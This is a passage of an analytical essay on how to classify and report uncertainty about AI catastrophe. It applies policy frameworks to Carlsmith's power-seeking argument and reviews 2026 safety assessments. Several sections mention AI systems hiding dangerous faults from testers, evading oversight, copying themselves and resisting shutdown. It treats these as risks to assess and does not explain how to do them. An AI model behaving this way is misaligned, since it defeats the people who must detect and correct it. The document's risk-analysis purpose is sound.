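People who govern rivers and forests are often as unsure about one another as about nature, so Dewulf and Biesbroek's *Nine lives of uncertainty in decision-making* classifies uncertainty by its object, meaning what a decision-maker is uncertain about. Substantive uncertainty concerns the problem, its causes and its solutions. Strategic uncertainty concerns what the other people involved will do, as when countries on the Nile are unsure of one another's plans for major new infrastructure. Institutional uncertainty concerns the rules, written and unwritten, and who has the authority to decide.

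Applying this to AI separates three questions that Carlsmith's chain combines: whether developers can detect a system that hides its faults, whether competitors will carry on regardless if one company finds such a fault, and whether anyone has the power to order a recall. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 20% chance that nobody finds the fault, a 15% chance that a competitor carries on even if somebody does, and a 12% chance that nobody can enforce a recall even if the first two problems don't arise. The chance of correction is then 0.8 × 0.85 × 0.88 ≈ 60%, which leaves a 40% chance of failure, matching Carlsmith's figure for damage growing into a permanent loss of power. Another forecaster could also reach 40% by giving the three problems chances of 5%, 10% and 30%. Both give Carlsmith's premise the same probability, but the first has reason to fund research on detecting faults and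 the second to campaign for a law on recalls.

People who reject Carlsmith's chain can use the same categories. Someone who expects gradual harm might ask the strategic question of whether companies that keep human staff will lose out to those that do not. A forecaster who counts past cases can say whether a recall law exists, even though the formula does not include the answer.

Dewulf and Biesbroek also distinguish three natures of uncertainty, which combine with the three objects to give the nine kinds in their title. The three natures are lack of knowledge, unpredictability and ambiguity, which means that people understand the issue through different frames. They expect more research to do little about ambiguity, and recommend methods that help people build a shared understanding. Including ambiguity suits the AI debate better than the original matrix's choice between "lack of knowledge"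 and "variability". When experts are confident in opposite answers because they see AI in different ways, an analyst can record ambiguity instead of recognised ignorance.

The scheme doesn't need a model of how harm comes about, but it does need some agreement about who is deciding what. In *Uncertainty Terminology*, Kwakkel, Mens and colleagues (2011) separate a governing system, such as a parliament and its laws, from the system it governs. They warn that analysts have to state the boundary because it is not obvious. The Dutch parliament usually belongs to the governing system, but becomes the governed one when people debate whether to reduce its membership. In Carlsmith's argument, companies and governments are the governing system and AI systems are the governed one. In the account of gradual disempowerment, governments are part of what goes wrong. Whether a government will lose interest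 in its citizens is therefore a substantive uncertainty in that account, but somebody planning a recall with that government would call it strategic.

The substantive category is also very broad. It includes disputes over how fast AI will improve, whether a catastrophe would be sudden or gradual, and how much to trust arguments that rely on a long chain of premises. Dewulf and Biesbroek developed their framework for people who have to act together, and it seems most useful for the parts of the AI debate that concern companies and governments.

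### Judging the quality of a number

NUSAP, which Silvio Funtowicz and Jerome Ravetz proposed in 1990, is a notation for scientific numbers. *The importance of uncertainty* sets it out as a table with a row for each object of the analysis and five columns, from which the name comes: numeral, unit, spread, assessment and pedigree. The last two are judgements in words. Assessment says how reliable the number is, and pedigree describes the process that produced it and how strong the evidence is. Two estimates with the same numeral can look very different in this notation:

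| | Yearly flood damage | Carlsmith's 2021 estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Numeral | 5 | 5 |
| Unit | Million euros a year | Per cent chance of existential catastrophe by 2070 |
| Spread | 1 to 20 | About 0.1 to 40 |
| Assessment | Rough, but reasonable for comparing options | Low reliability |
| Pedigree | Land-use maps, a short record of breaches and a method that flood analysts accept | One person's judgement of six premises, with no past cases to check it against |

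The judgements in the table are illustrative, but a minister who saw only the fives, without the rows below them, would miss most of what matters. NUSAP doesn't require the number to come from a model, so an engineer's unexplained guess of 5 million euros could have its own column, with "one engineer, thirty years of experience" as the pedigree.

NUSAP needs a number instead of the model that the matrix needs, so it leaves out people who object to quantities. Carlsmith's estimates of 65% for large damage and 40% for permanent loss of power could each have an entry, but Narayanan and Kapoor give no figure for the chance that organisations will correct their systems, and they doubt that anyone can give a well-founded one.

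Van der Sluijs and colleagues, who include Funtowicz and Ravetz, loosened this requirement in the Dutch guidance by letting analysts score the support for a statement, such as a claim that pollution will still exceed the legal limit after a new policy. Their criteria include evidence, theory, method and acceptance by other people. An analyst who scored the statement "developers will correct misaligned AI systems before they do great harm" would probably call the evidence weak, because nobody has yet had to correct a system as powerful as the ones Carlsmith describes. The opposite statement would probably score about the same. The score usefully shows how little evidence anyone has, but not why the experts disagree.

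### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

Disaster planners divide risk into hazard, exposure and vulnerability, and *AI-Related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2025) applies the same division to AI. Hazard is the source of harm, exposure covers the people and things it could reach, and vulnerability is how easily it would damage them. For the town, the hazard is the water, the exposure is the houses behind the dyke, and the vulnerability depends on whether residents have time to move their furniture upstairs.

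An AI system can be risky because of hazard, exposure or vulnerability alone. A fault in a system that manages road traffic could kill people, so the hazard is high. A system that recommends videos may do little harm to each user, but the largest platforms have more than 45 million users a month in the European Union, so exposure is high. A robot that helps to care for elderly people may be fairly harmless and have few users, but those users are vulnerable.

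Zanotti and colleagues then separate uncertainty that analysts can quantify from severe uncertainty, for which they cannot give meaningful probabilities. Their main example is general-purpose AI, which can do tasks that nobody trained it for. Once people know a system can write code, they can foresee somebody getting round its safeguards to write malicious software, but before its release they have no good way to say how likely this is. They also don't know how many people will use the system, or which users it could hurt most. Severe uncertainty can therefore affect all three components.

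Their account has no dimension called location, and they deliberately write about everyday harms instead of existential ones. An analyst could still use the three components as locations, but would then be using a model. Though small, the model links a cause to an effect, and anyone who uses it accepts that the harm has a source separate from its victims.

In Carlsmith's argument, a misaligned AI system is the hazard. Developers who repair it before release reduce the hazard, and governments that can shut it down afterwards reduce society's vulnerability. The components therefore usefully separate two parts of the dispute about correction. Exposure can be ignored because everyone is exposed. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is mainly about vulnerability. Gradual harm fits these components poorly. If people lose influence because institutions come to depend on AI, that dependence is both the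 hazard and the vulnerability, so an analyst who had to choose one would be guessing.

### Doubts about an argument

Every position in the AI debate comes as an argument, even when it comes without a model. An argument has premises, a conclusion, and an inference from one to the other. In *Argument-based tools to account for uncertainty in policy analysis and decision support*, Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn (2017) recommend analysing arguments when standard methods lack the information they need. The probabilities or values may be undetermined, or people may disagree about which options exist and how to frame them. One case in their collection *The Argumentative Turn in Policy Analysis* (2016) concerns proposals to cool the planet by spreading reflective particles in the stratosphere. Even after a thorough investigation, people can doubt whether anyone has thought of all the dangers. Conventional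 risk analysis is little help with that doubt because it starts from a list of known dangers.

Locating uncertainty in an argument does not mean throwing the model away. Betz (2016), in *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making*, treats a standard risk analysis as one argument that can stand beside others in a policy debate. For the town, it might go like this:

1. Floods cost the town an expected 5 million euros a year.
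2. Reinforcing the dyke would prevent this and cost 4 million euros a year.
3. The town should pay for any measure that costs less than the damage it prevents.
4. Therefore the town should reinforce the dyke.

The flood model supports the first premise and part of the second, so every uncertainty in that model's matrix is a doubt about one of these two premises. A resident could reply that the town once promised never to demolish the cottages on the dyke. That promise doesn't belong in the flood model, but it is a good premise for an opposing argument.

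An argument can be doubtful in four places. We can doubt whether a premise is true, for example whether floods cost 5 million euros a year. We can doubt an inference, which means doubting whether the conclusion follows from the premises. If the analysts had left out the third line, the two figures alone would not show that the town should do anything. We can doubt the conclusion's framing, which means doubting whether the argument answers the right question in clear terms. The council may have wanted to know how to keep people alive, and the answer might be sirens. Finally, some arguments may be missing, such as the danger that a stronger dyke would send the water into the next village.

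### Defeaters in safety cases

Engineers already record doubts in much this way. In many industries, companies have to write a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), borrowing from an earlier standard, defines this as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given setting. The British nuclear industry introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries have since adopted them for cars, health care and tall buildings. Engineers call a reason to doubt a safety case a defeater. *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a claim that a drone can fly safely in the current wind, where the defeater is that there might be unexpected turbulence higher up.

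Their examples of defeaters fit the four places fairly neatly. An incorrect assumption is a bad premise, a gap in the reasoning is a bad inference, an overly strict claim is a badly framed conclusion, and an unforeseen interaction is a missing argument. Gohar and colleagues propose a card for each defeater that records who raised it, when, which component it affects, why it matters and what the engineers did about it. The card would also keep the exchange of challenges and replies, since an argument that reviewers rejected can be as informative as one they accepted. They based the design on a review of 46 papers but have tried it on only two systems, so it is too early to say how well it works.

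*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) contains a worked safety case for AI, with a table of defeaters sorted by the part of the case they challenge. Some challenge the claim that the AI system can't do something dangerous. For example, comparing it with humans may understate the risk, because it could use strategies that no human would. Others challenge the company's oversight, and one challenges the main claim, which sets a target of 1 in 10,000 without deriving it from anything. The table also makes it easier to judge how serious a defeater is. Many of them would defeat the case if it relied only on the system's inability, but they matter less because it also relies heavily on oversight and other safeguards.

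In a safety case, one company makes one claim about one system, and the reviewers all argue about that claim. They can locate uncertainty in relation to it, much as flood analysts do with an agreed model. People who disagree about AI catastrophe do not share even a conclusion to argue about, so the method still needs to be tested on that harder case.

### Carlsmith's argument in four places

In outline, the main doubts about Carlsmith's argument can go in these places:

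| Place | Doubt | What might help |
|---|---|---|
| Premise | Whether developers will correct misaligned systems before the damage becomes large or permanent | Experiments on AI systems, studies of how companies respond to incidents |
| Premise | Whether a permanent loss of human power is a catastrophe even if people live well | Discussion of what makes a future good |
| Inference | Whether a long chain of estimated probabilities can support a figure for the whole | Checking how accurate such chains have been elsewhere |
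| Framing of the conclusion | Whether "existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070" is what a government needs to know about | Asking the government and the public which outcomes they care about |
| Missing arguments | Whether there are other routes to catastrophe, or reasons for safety, that the report does not consider | Inviting critics with different views to look for them |

Two of these entries did not fit well in the matrix. The doubt about long chains was missing from all four matrices, and here it is a doubt about an inference. The doubt about a permanent loss of power is mainly a question of values. Brun and Betz (2016), in *Analysing practical argumentation*, point out that an argument for doing something is generally invalid unless at least one premise states what people ought to do. The sixth premise is only a judgment about an outcome, so anyone who argues from Carlsmith's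 5% to a policy must add a rule, perhaps that governments should not tolerate a 5% chance of catastrophe. A critic can then accept the 5% and dispute the rule.

Where a doubt lies also affects which evidence is worth collecting. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), a proposal for improving safety cases, requires evidence to distinguish a claim from its alternatives. Suppose a company argues that it corrects faults in time and shows that it has found and repaired 500 of them. It might have found those 500 even if its systems were good at hiding their most dangerous faults. The record supports the premise that developers repair the faults they find, but it is little evidence that they find the ones that matter. A better test would be to plant hidden faults and count how many the company's testers find.

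Missing arguments are the hardest to deal with, because people can't list arguments they haven't thought of. *Assurance 2.0* recommends actively building a case for the opposite claim to counter confirmation bias. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) adds that people outside the company should join the search for defeaters. It also warns that it is very difficult to put a credible number on confidence in a safety case. Sorting doubts into an argument's four places doesn't measure them, so an analyst can see that both a premise and the framing are in doubt without knowing which doubt matters more.

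### Does an argument need an agreed reconstruction?

Critics can object that this only moves the difficulty to reconstructing the argument. Carlsmith numbered the premises, but most people do not, so an analyst has to choose the premises, supply missing ones and decide what supports what. Brun and Betz accept that several competing reconstructions are usually possible at every step. An analyst should stay close to what the person said and, among equally accurate readings, choose the most favourable one, but these aims can conflict, and no formal procedure resolves the conflict.

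How an analyst reconstructs an argument can also decide where a doubt belongs. An analyst who merged Carlsmith's premises about large damage and permanent loss of power would have one doubtful premise at 26% instead of two at 65% and 40%. Even whether something is a premise or an inference depends on how the analyst writes the argument. Brun and Betz prefer to turn a controversial inference into a premise that critics can attack. Carlsmith's argument could then state that the first three premises together have at least a 21% chance, that the next two have at least a 26% chance given the first three, and that the last has at least a 95% chance given all the others. The conclusion that the risk is at least about 5% follows by arithmetic, so nobody can fault the inference. A critic of long chains would instead have to attack a premise such as "careful judgement can give well-founded probabilities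 for each step", so the doubt would have moved, as the doubt about flood warnings did when the analyst rewrote the formula.

Cacean, in the 2024 dissertation *Content Analysis of Argumentation Structures*, argues that more precise instructions for analysts can't remove all of this latitude, because many texts allow different interpretations of what their arguments are and how they relate. Brun and Betz discuss an argument against nuclear power from a debaters' handbook: people once expected it to be too cheap to meter, yet taxpayers still subsidise it. This could support the complaint that nuclear power is expensive, undermine the claim that it would solve an energy crisis, or count directly against nuclear power. LeCun's remark that people have always found countermeasures to new technologies can also be read in more than one way. It could be a reason to expect developers to correct their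 AI systems, or a count of past cases that does not depend on what developers do.

Cacean proposes treating analysts like measuring instruments that give slightly different readings. If many trained analysts reconstruct the same text, researchers can estimate how often each interpretation occurs, and test whether two texts differ by more than the variation between analysts would explain. If eight out of ten analysts read LeCun's remark as a count of past cases, researchers can report that proportion. That would be more honest than presenting one interpretation as the structure of the argument, although it requires ten analysts instead of one.

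### A map of rival arguments

The objection shows that argument analysis needs interpretation, but that is a weaker requirement than agreement on a model. Brun and Betz represent a debate as an argument map, a network in which arrows show how arguments support or attack one another. One argument supports another if its conclusion is, or implies, one of the other's premises, and attacks it if its conclusion contradicts one of them. The map shows only what follows if the premises are true, so people who disagree about which premises are true can still use the same map.

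Here is how the dispute about correction might look in such a map:

| Argument | Connection |
|---|---|
| Chain of premises | Has a premise that correction may well fail |
| Normal technology | Concludes that organisations will find faults before they trust a system, which attacks that premise |
| Gradual harm | Concludes that people can lose their influence even if developers correct every fault, which attacks any argument that treats correction as enough for safety |
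| Past cases | Concludes that catastrophes of a certain kind are rare or common, and connects to the chain only if both are about the same kind |

The separate matrices recorded the same dispute as one entry under parameters, two mostly under context, and one gap, with nothing to connect them. The map shows the connections and doesn't need a variable common to all four arguments. The argument from gradual harm contains no probability and has a different outcome from Carlsmith's, but it can still contradict the claim that well-behaved AI systems would be enough to keep people safe.

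Two claims contradict each other only if they use the same words to mean the same thing. Carlsmith's 5% chance that people permanently lose power by 2070 does not contradict a 0.03% chance of human extinction per century, since people could lose power and survive. An analyst should therefore not draw an arrow between them without first arguing that a loss of power usually ends in extinction.

Brun and Betz use argument maps to check whether a person's opinions fit together. Their basic rule is that nobody should accept both an argument and another that attacks it. So a person can't fully accept both Carlsmith's chain and the argument that organisations will find faults in time. But someone could accept the second argument and still expect gradual harm, believing that developers will do their job and that people will lose their influence anyway. A minister who knew only this person's p(doom)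 would not know that they think tests of AI systems are going well but want something done about jobs and taxes.

Probabilities make the rule harder to apply. Brun and Betz's chapter covers arguments whose conclusions follow with certainty, but not reasoning that only makes a conclusion likely. An analyst can write a probability into a premise, as in "there is at least a 26% chance", but an argument attacking that premise then has to conclude that the chance is lower than 26%. Narayanan and Kapoor say that correction is likely to work but give no percentage. The analyst would have to invent one or show them attacking only the premise that well-founded probabilities are possible, and either choice would lose part of their view.

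The map is useful only if people recognise their own arguments in it, which they can do without accepting anyone else's. This seems achievable, since the concerned and sceptical forecasters in the eight-week search for cruxes managed to summarise each other's arguments. But Koçak and colleagues found that speakers often leave premises unstated, so whoever draws the map has to go back and ask the speakers about them.

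An argument map also does not settle what an official should believe. Brun and Betz call it irrational to decide by counting the arguments on each side, because a claim can be false despite many supporting arguments and an argument can be sound despite many attacks. They let a person accept any argument if that person is willing to give up enough other beliefs and arguments. Some computer scientists use a stricter method, in which people must accept every argument that nobody has attacked. The two methods may often agree in a debate as old as the one about nuclear power, but many arguments about AI are recent and have no published reply. An official who followed the stricter method would have to accept them until somebody wrote one.

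## How do international assessments report disagreement without a shared model?

Most officials will read a scientific panel's summary of the AI debate rather than an argument map of it. Three such summaries appeared in 2026: the second *International AI Safety Report* in February and, in July, a preliminary report by a United Nations panel and a set of research priorities called the Singapore Consensus. All three cover loss of control, meaning scenarios in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, but none of them sorts its uncertainties about it by location in a model.

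The three are less independent than they look because the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the first, co-chairs the UN panel and sat on the steering committee for the third.

### Why experts disagree about loss of control

The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024) sets out procedures under which the report's writers should acknowledge where and why experts disagree, and can note dissenting views if differences remain. The latest edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), reports that some experts consider loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it could be. It traces the disagreement to three questions: what future AI systems will be able to do, whether they will tend to use their abilities against people, and where people will deploy them.

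They also treat the three as conditions that must all hold, which makes a small fault tree with an "and" gate. One expert might put the conditions at 80%, 50% and 50%, which gives a 20% chance of losing control. A second might agree about the first two but see only a 0.25% chance that people deploy such systems where they could do so much harm, which gives 0.1%. A third might keep both 50% figures but see only a 0.4% chance that AI systems ever become capable enough, which also gives 0.1%. Bengio and colleagues give no figures for the three conditions, so an official can't tell whether more sceptics doubt that AI will become capable enough or that people will deploy it so dangerously.

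Readers cannot always tell whether a dispute is over probabilities or over models. Bengio and colleagues describe sceptics who argue either that AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. The first argument amounts to giving one condition a very low probability. The second could amount to the same thing, or it could reflect Narayanan and Kapoor's view that organisations do not trust a system with anything important until it has proved itself, which is a different model of how AI comes to have power.

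Bengio and colleagues set the boundary of the system in a footnote, which limits the section on loss of control to the active kind, in which AI systems undermine human control. It leaves out the passive kind, in which people come to rely on AI for important decisions, though a section on human autonomy covers part of it. Most of what Kulveit and colleagues fear therefore falls outside the section on loss of control. Raymond Douglas, one of Kulveit's co-authors, was in the report's writing group, as were Kasirzadeh and Kapoor, and Narayanan was a senior adviser. People behind three competing accounts of AI risk helped with the report, but the section on loss of control does not compare their accounts.

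The section on jobs is clearer. Bengio and colleagues explain that economists disagree partly because they make different assumptions about whether AI will eventually do nearly all tasks more cheaply than people, and whether new kinds of work will appear. Bengio and colleagues say the effects will probably be muted if AI systems remain narrow, improve gradually and spread slowly, but wages and employment could fall a great deal if AI surpasses people at nearly everything. A reader can match each finding to its assumptions, probably because economists had already written those assumptions into models. For loss of control, Bengio and colleagues list a lack of detailed threat modelling among the gaps in the evidence.

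### Four scenarios for 2030

Bengio and colleagues also include four scenarios for AI progress up to 2030, which the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, developed with them. Each has a historical parallel:

| Scenario | AI systems in 2030 | Parallel |
|---|---|---|
| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably and with much human help | The speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
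| Progress slows | Work as useful assistants | The discovery of antibiotics after the 1960s |
| Progress continues | Complete many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Moore's law for computer chips |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at mental work and pursue broad goals on their own | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

Bengio and colleagues call all four scenarios plausible and report little agreement about which is most likely. In the uncertainty matrix, this is scenario uncertainty about an input, the future abilities of AI systems. The section on loss of control cites the chapter with the scenarios but does not include an explanation of how the risk would differ between them. One sentence on each scenario would have helped. If progress stalled, for example, the first condition would probably fail, and the experts' disagreements about the other two would matter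 much less before 2030.

The same chapter contains a dispute that is easy to recognise as one over numbers, because both groups answered the same question. Researchers asked forecasters how likely it was that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years to 2024. AI forecasting experts gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters gave 8%.

### A broad consensus

The United Nations (2026) describes its panel as 40 scientists and experts from every region who serve in a personal capacity. In the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026), the members say their job is to document scientific consensus and disagreements. They present the text as a broad consensus and say that members are not expected to endorse every point.

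The panel writes that the risk of losing control of AI grows significantly as people give AI agents more freedom to act, and that current methods of oversight cannot manage it. The passage does not mention the experts who find this scenario implausible, or say how large the risk is. A rise from 0.01% to 0.1% would fit the wording, and so would a rise from 10% to 20%. When the United Nations published the report, Bengio said that science currently cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm. That is true whether the chance is 0.1% or 20%, so both concerned and sceptical experts could agree with it.

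*UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, published in Tech Policy Press, argues that the panel smoothed over its differences despite its mandate to record them. This criticism is fair for loss of control but less fair for the report as a whole, which is preliminary. The first full report is due in 2027.

The panel also lists, by subject, seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions. They include jobs, the environment and AI's supply chain, but not loss of control. The panel offers the list only as examples, and elsewhere it calls methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems underdeveloped. Still, an official who read only the list might think that scientists understand loss of control better than they understand the supply chain.

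The economic findings are much more informative. Forecasts of AI's economic effects differ about tenfold, and the panel gives the assumptions behind some of them. It also reports a survey of economists, AI researchers, policy professionals and superforecasters. The economists' median forecast for growth in total factor productivity (output for a given amount of labour and capital) was about 1.2% a year by 2030, rising to between 1.9% and 2.0% if AI progressed rapidly. According to a footnote, most of the disagreement was within scenarios, not between them. The panel infers that the experts disagree more about how labour markets will absorb AI than about how fast AI will advance.

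This comes close to classifying uncertainty by location. The scenarios represent an input, the speed of AI progress, and the footnote shows that most of the disagreement would remain even if that input were known perfectly. But the calculation does not show whether the remaining disagreement concerns parameters or structure. Two economists who both assume rapid progress might disagree about a parameter, such as how easily AI can replace a worker, or about structure, such as whether the model allows new jobs to appear. Someone would have to ask them for their models to find out.

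### Agreement on what to study

The Singapore Consensus has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, who agreed on which research matters most. That is easier than agreeing on how likely a catastrophe is, because people with very different models can want the same experiment. The Singapore Consensus sorts these priorities by a kind of location, but the locations are stages in the life of an AI system instead of parts of a model. The stages are assessing the risk, building the system, controlling it and preparing society for failures.

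*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes assessing the risk of losing control as "much more of a predictive pursuit than an empirical science". Casper and Mindermann want assessors to measure whether AI systems can undermine human control, for instance by evading oversight or acquiring money and computing power, and how often and why the systems do so. Researchers can track early signs of these abilities, such as a system copying itself to another computer or resisting shutdown. Casper and Mindermann add that such results are evidence about particular abilities, not about whether current systems could cause a full loss of control. Tests can measure the abilities, but working out how they would combine to cause harm requires a model. Casper and Mindermann also note that AI assessors do not yet widely use the structured risk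 analysis that is common in nuclear safety.

The policy summary calls for clear red lines. People who disagree about probabilities might still agree on a red line. For example, a forecaster who puts the risk at 20% and one who puts it at 0.1% could both accept that no company should release a system that copies itself without permission, if the rule has few drawbacks.

Casper and Mindermann define loss of control more widely than Bengio and colleagues do. They include people passively giving up control, people deliberately releasing highly autonomous systems, and the gradual loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. The same expert could therefore give a low probability under the narrower definition and a high probability under the wider one, and a reader might mistake this difference in context for a disagreement about how likely the same outcome is.

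### Which findings hold under which argument?

A report could be more informative by stating each finding separately for each rival argument. The entries below show how this might look for one finding from each of the three assessments. Like the earlier placements in the matrix, they are an interpretation.

| Finding | Chain of premises | Gradual harm | Normal technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Losing control takes capable systems, harmful tendencies and an opportunity (Bengio and colleagues) | Holds, since the conditions resemble Carlsmith's premises | Does not hold, since people can lose influence to systems that do as they are told | Holds, but the opportunity matters most |
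| The risk grows as AI agents gain freedom to act (United Nations) | Holds unless developers' corrections keep pace | Holds even if oversight of each system works | Holds only if organisations grant freedom faster than they test |
| Tests for early signs make the assessment more concrete (Casper and Mindermann) | Holds | Holds for little of the harm | Holds in part, since use matters more than ability |

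The argument from past cases has no column because its formula has no place for any of these findings.

An official reading the table would learn that the UN panel's finding has the widest support, but that each argument gives a different reason for it and suggests a different response: better correction, less dependence on AI, or slower adoption. The original sentence contains none of this. The table also shows that the February report's three conditions exclude one of the arguments, even though they look like neutral common ground.

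A panel of forty scientists might find conditional statements easier to sign. A sceptic can accept "if Carlsmith's chain is right, the risk grows" without believing in the chain. But a table gives each argument equal space, however good or bad the evidence for it is. The panel would have to say how strong it thinks each argument is, and that may be the disagreement it was trying to avoid.

### What deep uncertainty means

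Even a perfect report of this kind would leave a government to make its decision with several models. Methods for decisions under deep uncertainty were developed for this situation. Uncertainty is deep when people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right models, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. Any one of these is enough under the definition in RAND's *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty*, and the debate over AI catastrophe has all three. In the uncertainty matrix, doubt about the right models is mostly about model structure, while doubt about the probabilities is about the level of uncertainty, because it means that nobody can treat the inputs and parameters statistically. Disagreement over the value of outcomes does not clearly fit in any row.

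Kwakkel, in *Managing deep uncertainty*, gives three sources of deep uncertainty. Complex systems are hard to predict even in principle, they keep changing, and the people involved disagree about what the system is and which problem needs solving. *Coping with the Wickedness of Public Policy Problems* adds that decisions can also make the future uncertain, because people make them repeatedly and each one changes the system. For example, a warning about AI that led to strict new rules would change the risk it described.

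In *Deep Uncertainty*, Walker, Lempert and Kwakkel count uncertainty about model structure among the kinds that probabilities cannot handle. They quote the analyst Quade, who wrote in 1989 that chance variations are "among the least of our worries" compared with what we do not know about the world and about people. Analysts who average across rival models disagree, since they assign each model a probability. The dispute is mainly about whether those probabilities can be justified.

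### Running many models

In Scientia's *Dr Robert Lempert*, Lempert, a RAND researcher, recounts that when the British fleet set sail for the Falkland Islands in 1982, sceptics challenged military modellers to predict the battle, since they knew the forces on both sides in detail and had a month to run their models. The modellers declined, saying their models were only for "insight".

Steve Bankes of RAND found a better answer in exploratory modelling. Analysts run a model many times with different assumptions, or run several different models, and record which assumptions lead to which results, without treating any one set of assumptions as the best guess. Each run shows only what would happen if its assumptions were true, so a model can be useful even if its forecasts are poor.

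Robust decision making applies this to a choice between policies. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with using models and data to describe one best-estimate future. The example of the town behind the dyke can illustrate the steps.

First, the council lists its options, the outcome it cares about and the models in dispute. Two engineers agree that a breach would do 500 million euros of damage, but one thinks the water will come over the top and the other thinks the soil underneath will give way. Raising the dyke costs 2 million euros a year and prevents the first kind of breach but not the second. Sirens cost half a million euros a year and prevent 40% of the damage from either kind of breach. The council wants the total yearly cost, including expected damage, to be at most 6 million euros.

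Second, the analysts run every option through every combination of model and breach chance. Each group of three numbers gives the total cost, in millions of euros a year, for breach chances of 1 in 200, 1 in 100 and 1 in 50:

| Option | Water comes over the top | Soil gives way | Goes over 6 million when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2.5, 5, 10 | 2.5, 5, 10 | The chance is 1 in 50 |
| Raise the dyke | 2, 2, 2 | 4.5, 7, 12 | The soil is weak and the chance is at least 1 in 100 |
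| Sirens | 2, 3.5, 6.5 | 2, 3.5, 6.5 | The chance is 1 in 50 |
| Raise the dyke and install sirens | 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | 4, 5.5, 8.5 | The soil is weak and the chance is 1 in 50 |

Third, they look for the conditions under which each option fails, which are in the last column. They can check six runs by eye, but with thousands they use a computer to search for the few assumptions that best predict failure. The two measures combined fail in only one of the six runs, but this doesn't mean they have a five-in-six chance of success, because the analysts chose the runs and nobody has said how likely each one is.

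Finally, the council uses the failures to improve the plan. The combination fails only if the soil is weak, so the council should survey the soil and be ready to strengthen the base of the dyke. The analysts then test the new plan in the same way.

The council learned which research to pay for from the conditions under which the plans failed, without having to decide which engineer was right or how much to trust each of them. Deciding what research to fund is one of the main reasons analysts classify uncertainty by location.

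### Testing an AI policy this way

Lempert (2025), in *Decision Making under Deep Uncertainty and the Great Acceleration*, recommends that policy analysis in a fast-changing world use several models and involve the people affected, in the hope of repairing the broken conversation between experts, decision-makers and the public. In AI policy, the four OECD scenarios are a start. Bengio and colleagues conclude from them that planning for several scenarios is essential, and that regulators should consider rules that can adapt to, or withstand, rapid changes in AI progress, but they do not test any particular rule against the scenarios.

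The next step could start from a trade-off they describe. Keeping AI systems out of critical infrastructure may sacrifice benefits, while letting them in may increase the risk if the safeguards are poor. Suppose a government considers a rule that AI agents may not act on power grids or payment systems without a person's approval. An analyst could test it against the scenarios and the rival arguments:

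- If Carlsmith's chain is right and progress accelerates, the rule takes away some of the opportunities that a power-seeking system would need.
- If progress stalls, the rule costs some convenience and prevents little, whichever argument is right.
- If AI is a normal technology, careful organisations would demand such approval anyway, so the rule mostly restrains the careless ones.
- If people are gradually losing influence, the rule does little in any scenario, because companies can still replace their staff and hand over decisions everywhere else.

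The rule therefore offers protection with little burden under two of the arguments but is nearly useless under the third. Like the raised dyke, it has an identifiable weakness, which the government could cover with a second measure, such as tracking how many major company decisions AI systems make. None of this requires anyone to give a p(doom), so Narayanan and Kapoor, who think such probabilities lack a foundation, could take part alongside forecasters who trust those probabilities.

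The approach can also avoid the dispute over long chains of premises, which did not fit into any of the four matrices. Someone who doubts that a long chain can support a forecast may still accept it as a test of a policy, just as an engineer tests a bridge design against a storm that may never happen.

### Who chooses the models?

The main objection to these methods is that someone still chooses the models. If the town had consulted only the first engineer, raising the dyke would have looked perfect. Leaving a model out is like giving it a weight of zero, and the analysts may do this without noticing. Including too many models can be just as bad. If a third engineer says that the town is sinking and will be lost whatever the council does, every option fails in that engineer's runs, and no plan can pass every test.

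One partial reply is that the choice of models is at least visible. Anyone can see which models the analysts ran and ask them to add another, whereas people may find it hard to contest an average that gives their model a weight of 3%. Lempert stresses involving the people affected so that such requests come early. Analysts can also answer the third engineer by replacing the fixed limit with a measure of each option's regret, which is how much worse it does in a given run than the best option for that run. In the two engineers' runs, the largest regret is 8 million euros a year for doing nothing, 5.5 million for raising the dyke, 4.5 million for the sirens and 2 million for the combination. If the town is doomed, the options differ only in what they cost to carry out, so the combination's largest regret rises to 2.5 million and the others stay the same. Adding the third engineer's model therefore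 no longer rules out every option, and it does not change the ranking.

The second part of the objection is harder to answer. The models must produce outcomes that someone can compare. Both flood engineers give their answers in euros, but the rival arguments about AI concern different outcomes. Analysts don't need a common unit, because they can ask whether a policy does acceptably on each outcome separately. They do need a limit for each outcome, though, and people disagree about the limits. They also need a model they can run. For gradual harm, an analyst would have to turn a verbal argument into rates and feedbacks, and Kulveit and colleagues might not recognise their argument in the result.

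Sometimes no option does acceptably well in every case, as with the choice between restricting powerful AI and making it widely available. Running more models would not remove this conflict. The analysts could look for a mixed policy, such as open access with restrictions that take effect if tests reveal certain abilities, and find out how late the restrictions could start and still work. If the mixed policy failed too, the government would have to decide which failure it would rather risk.
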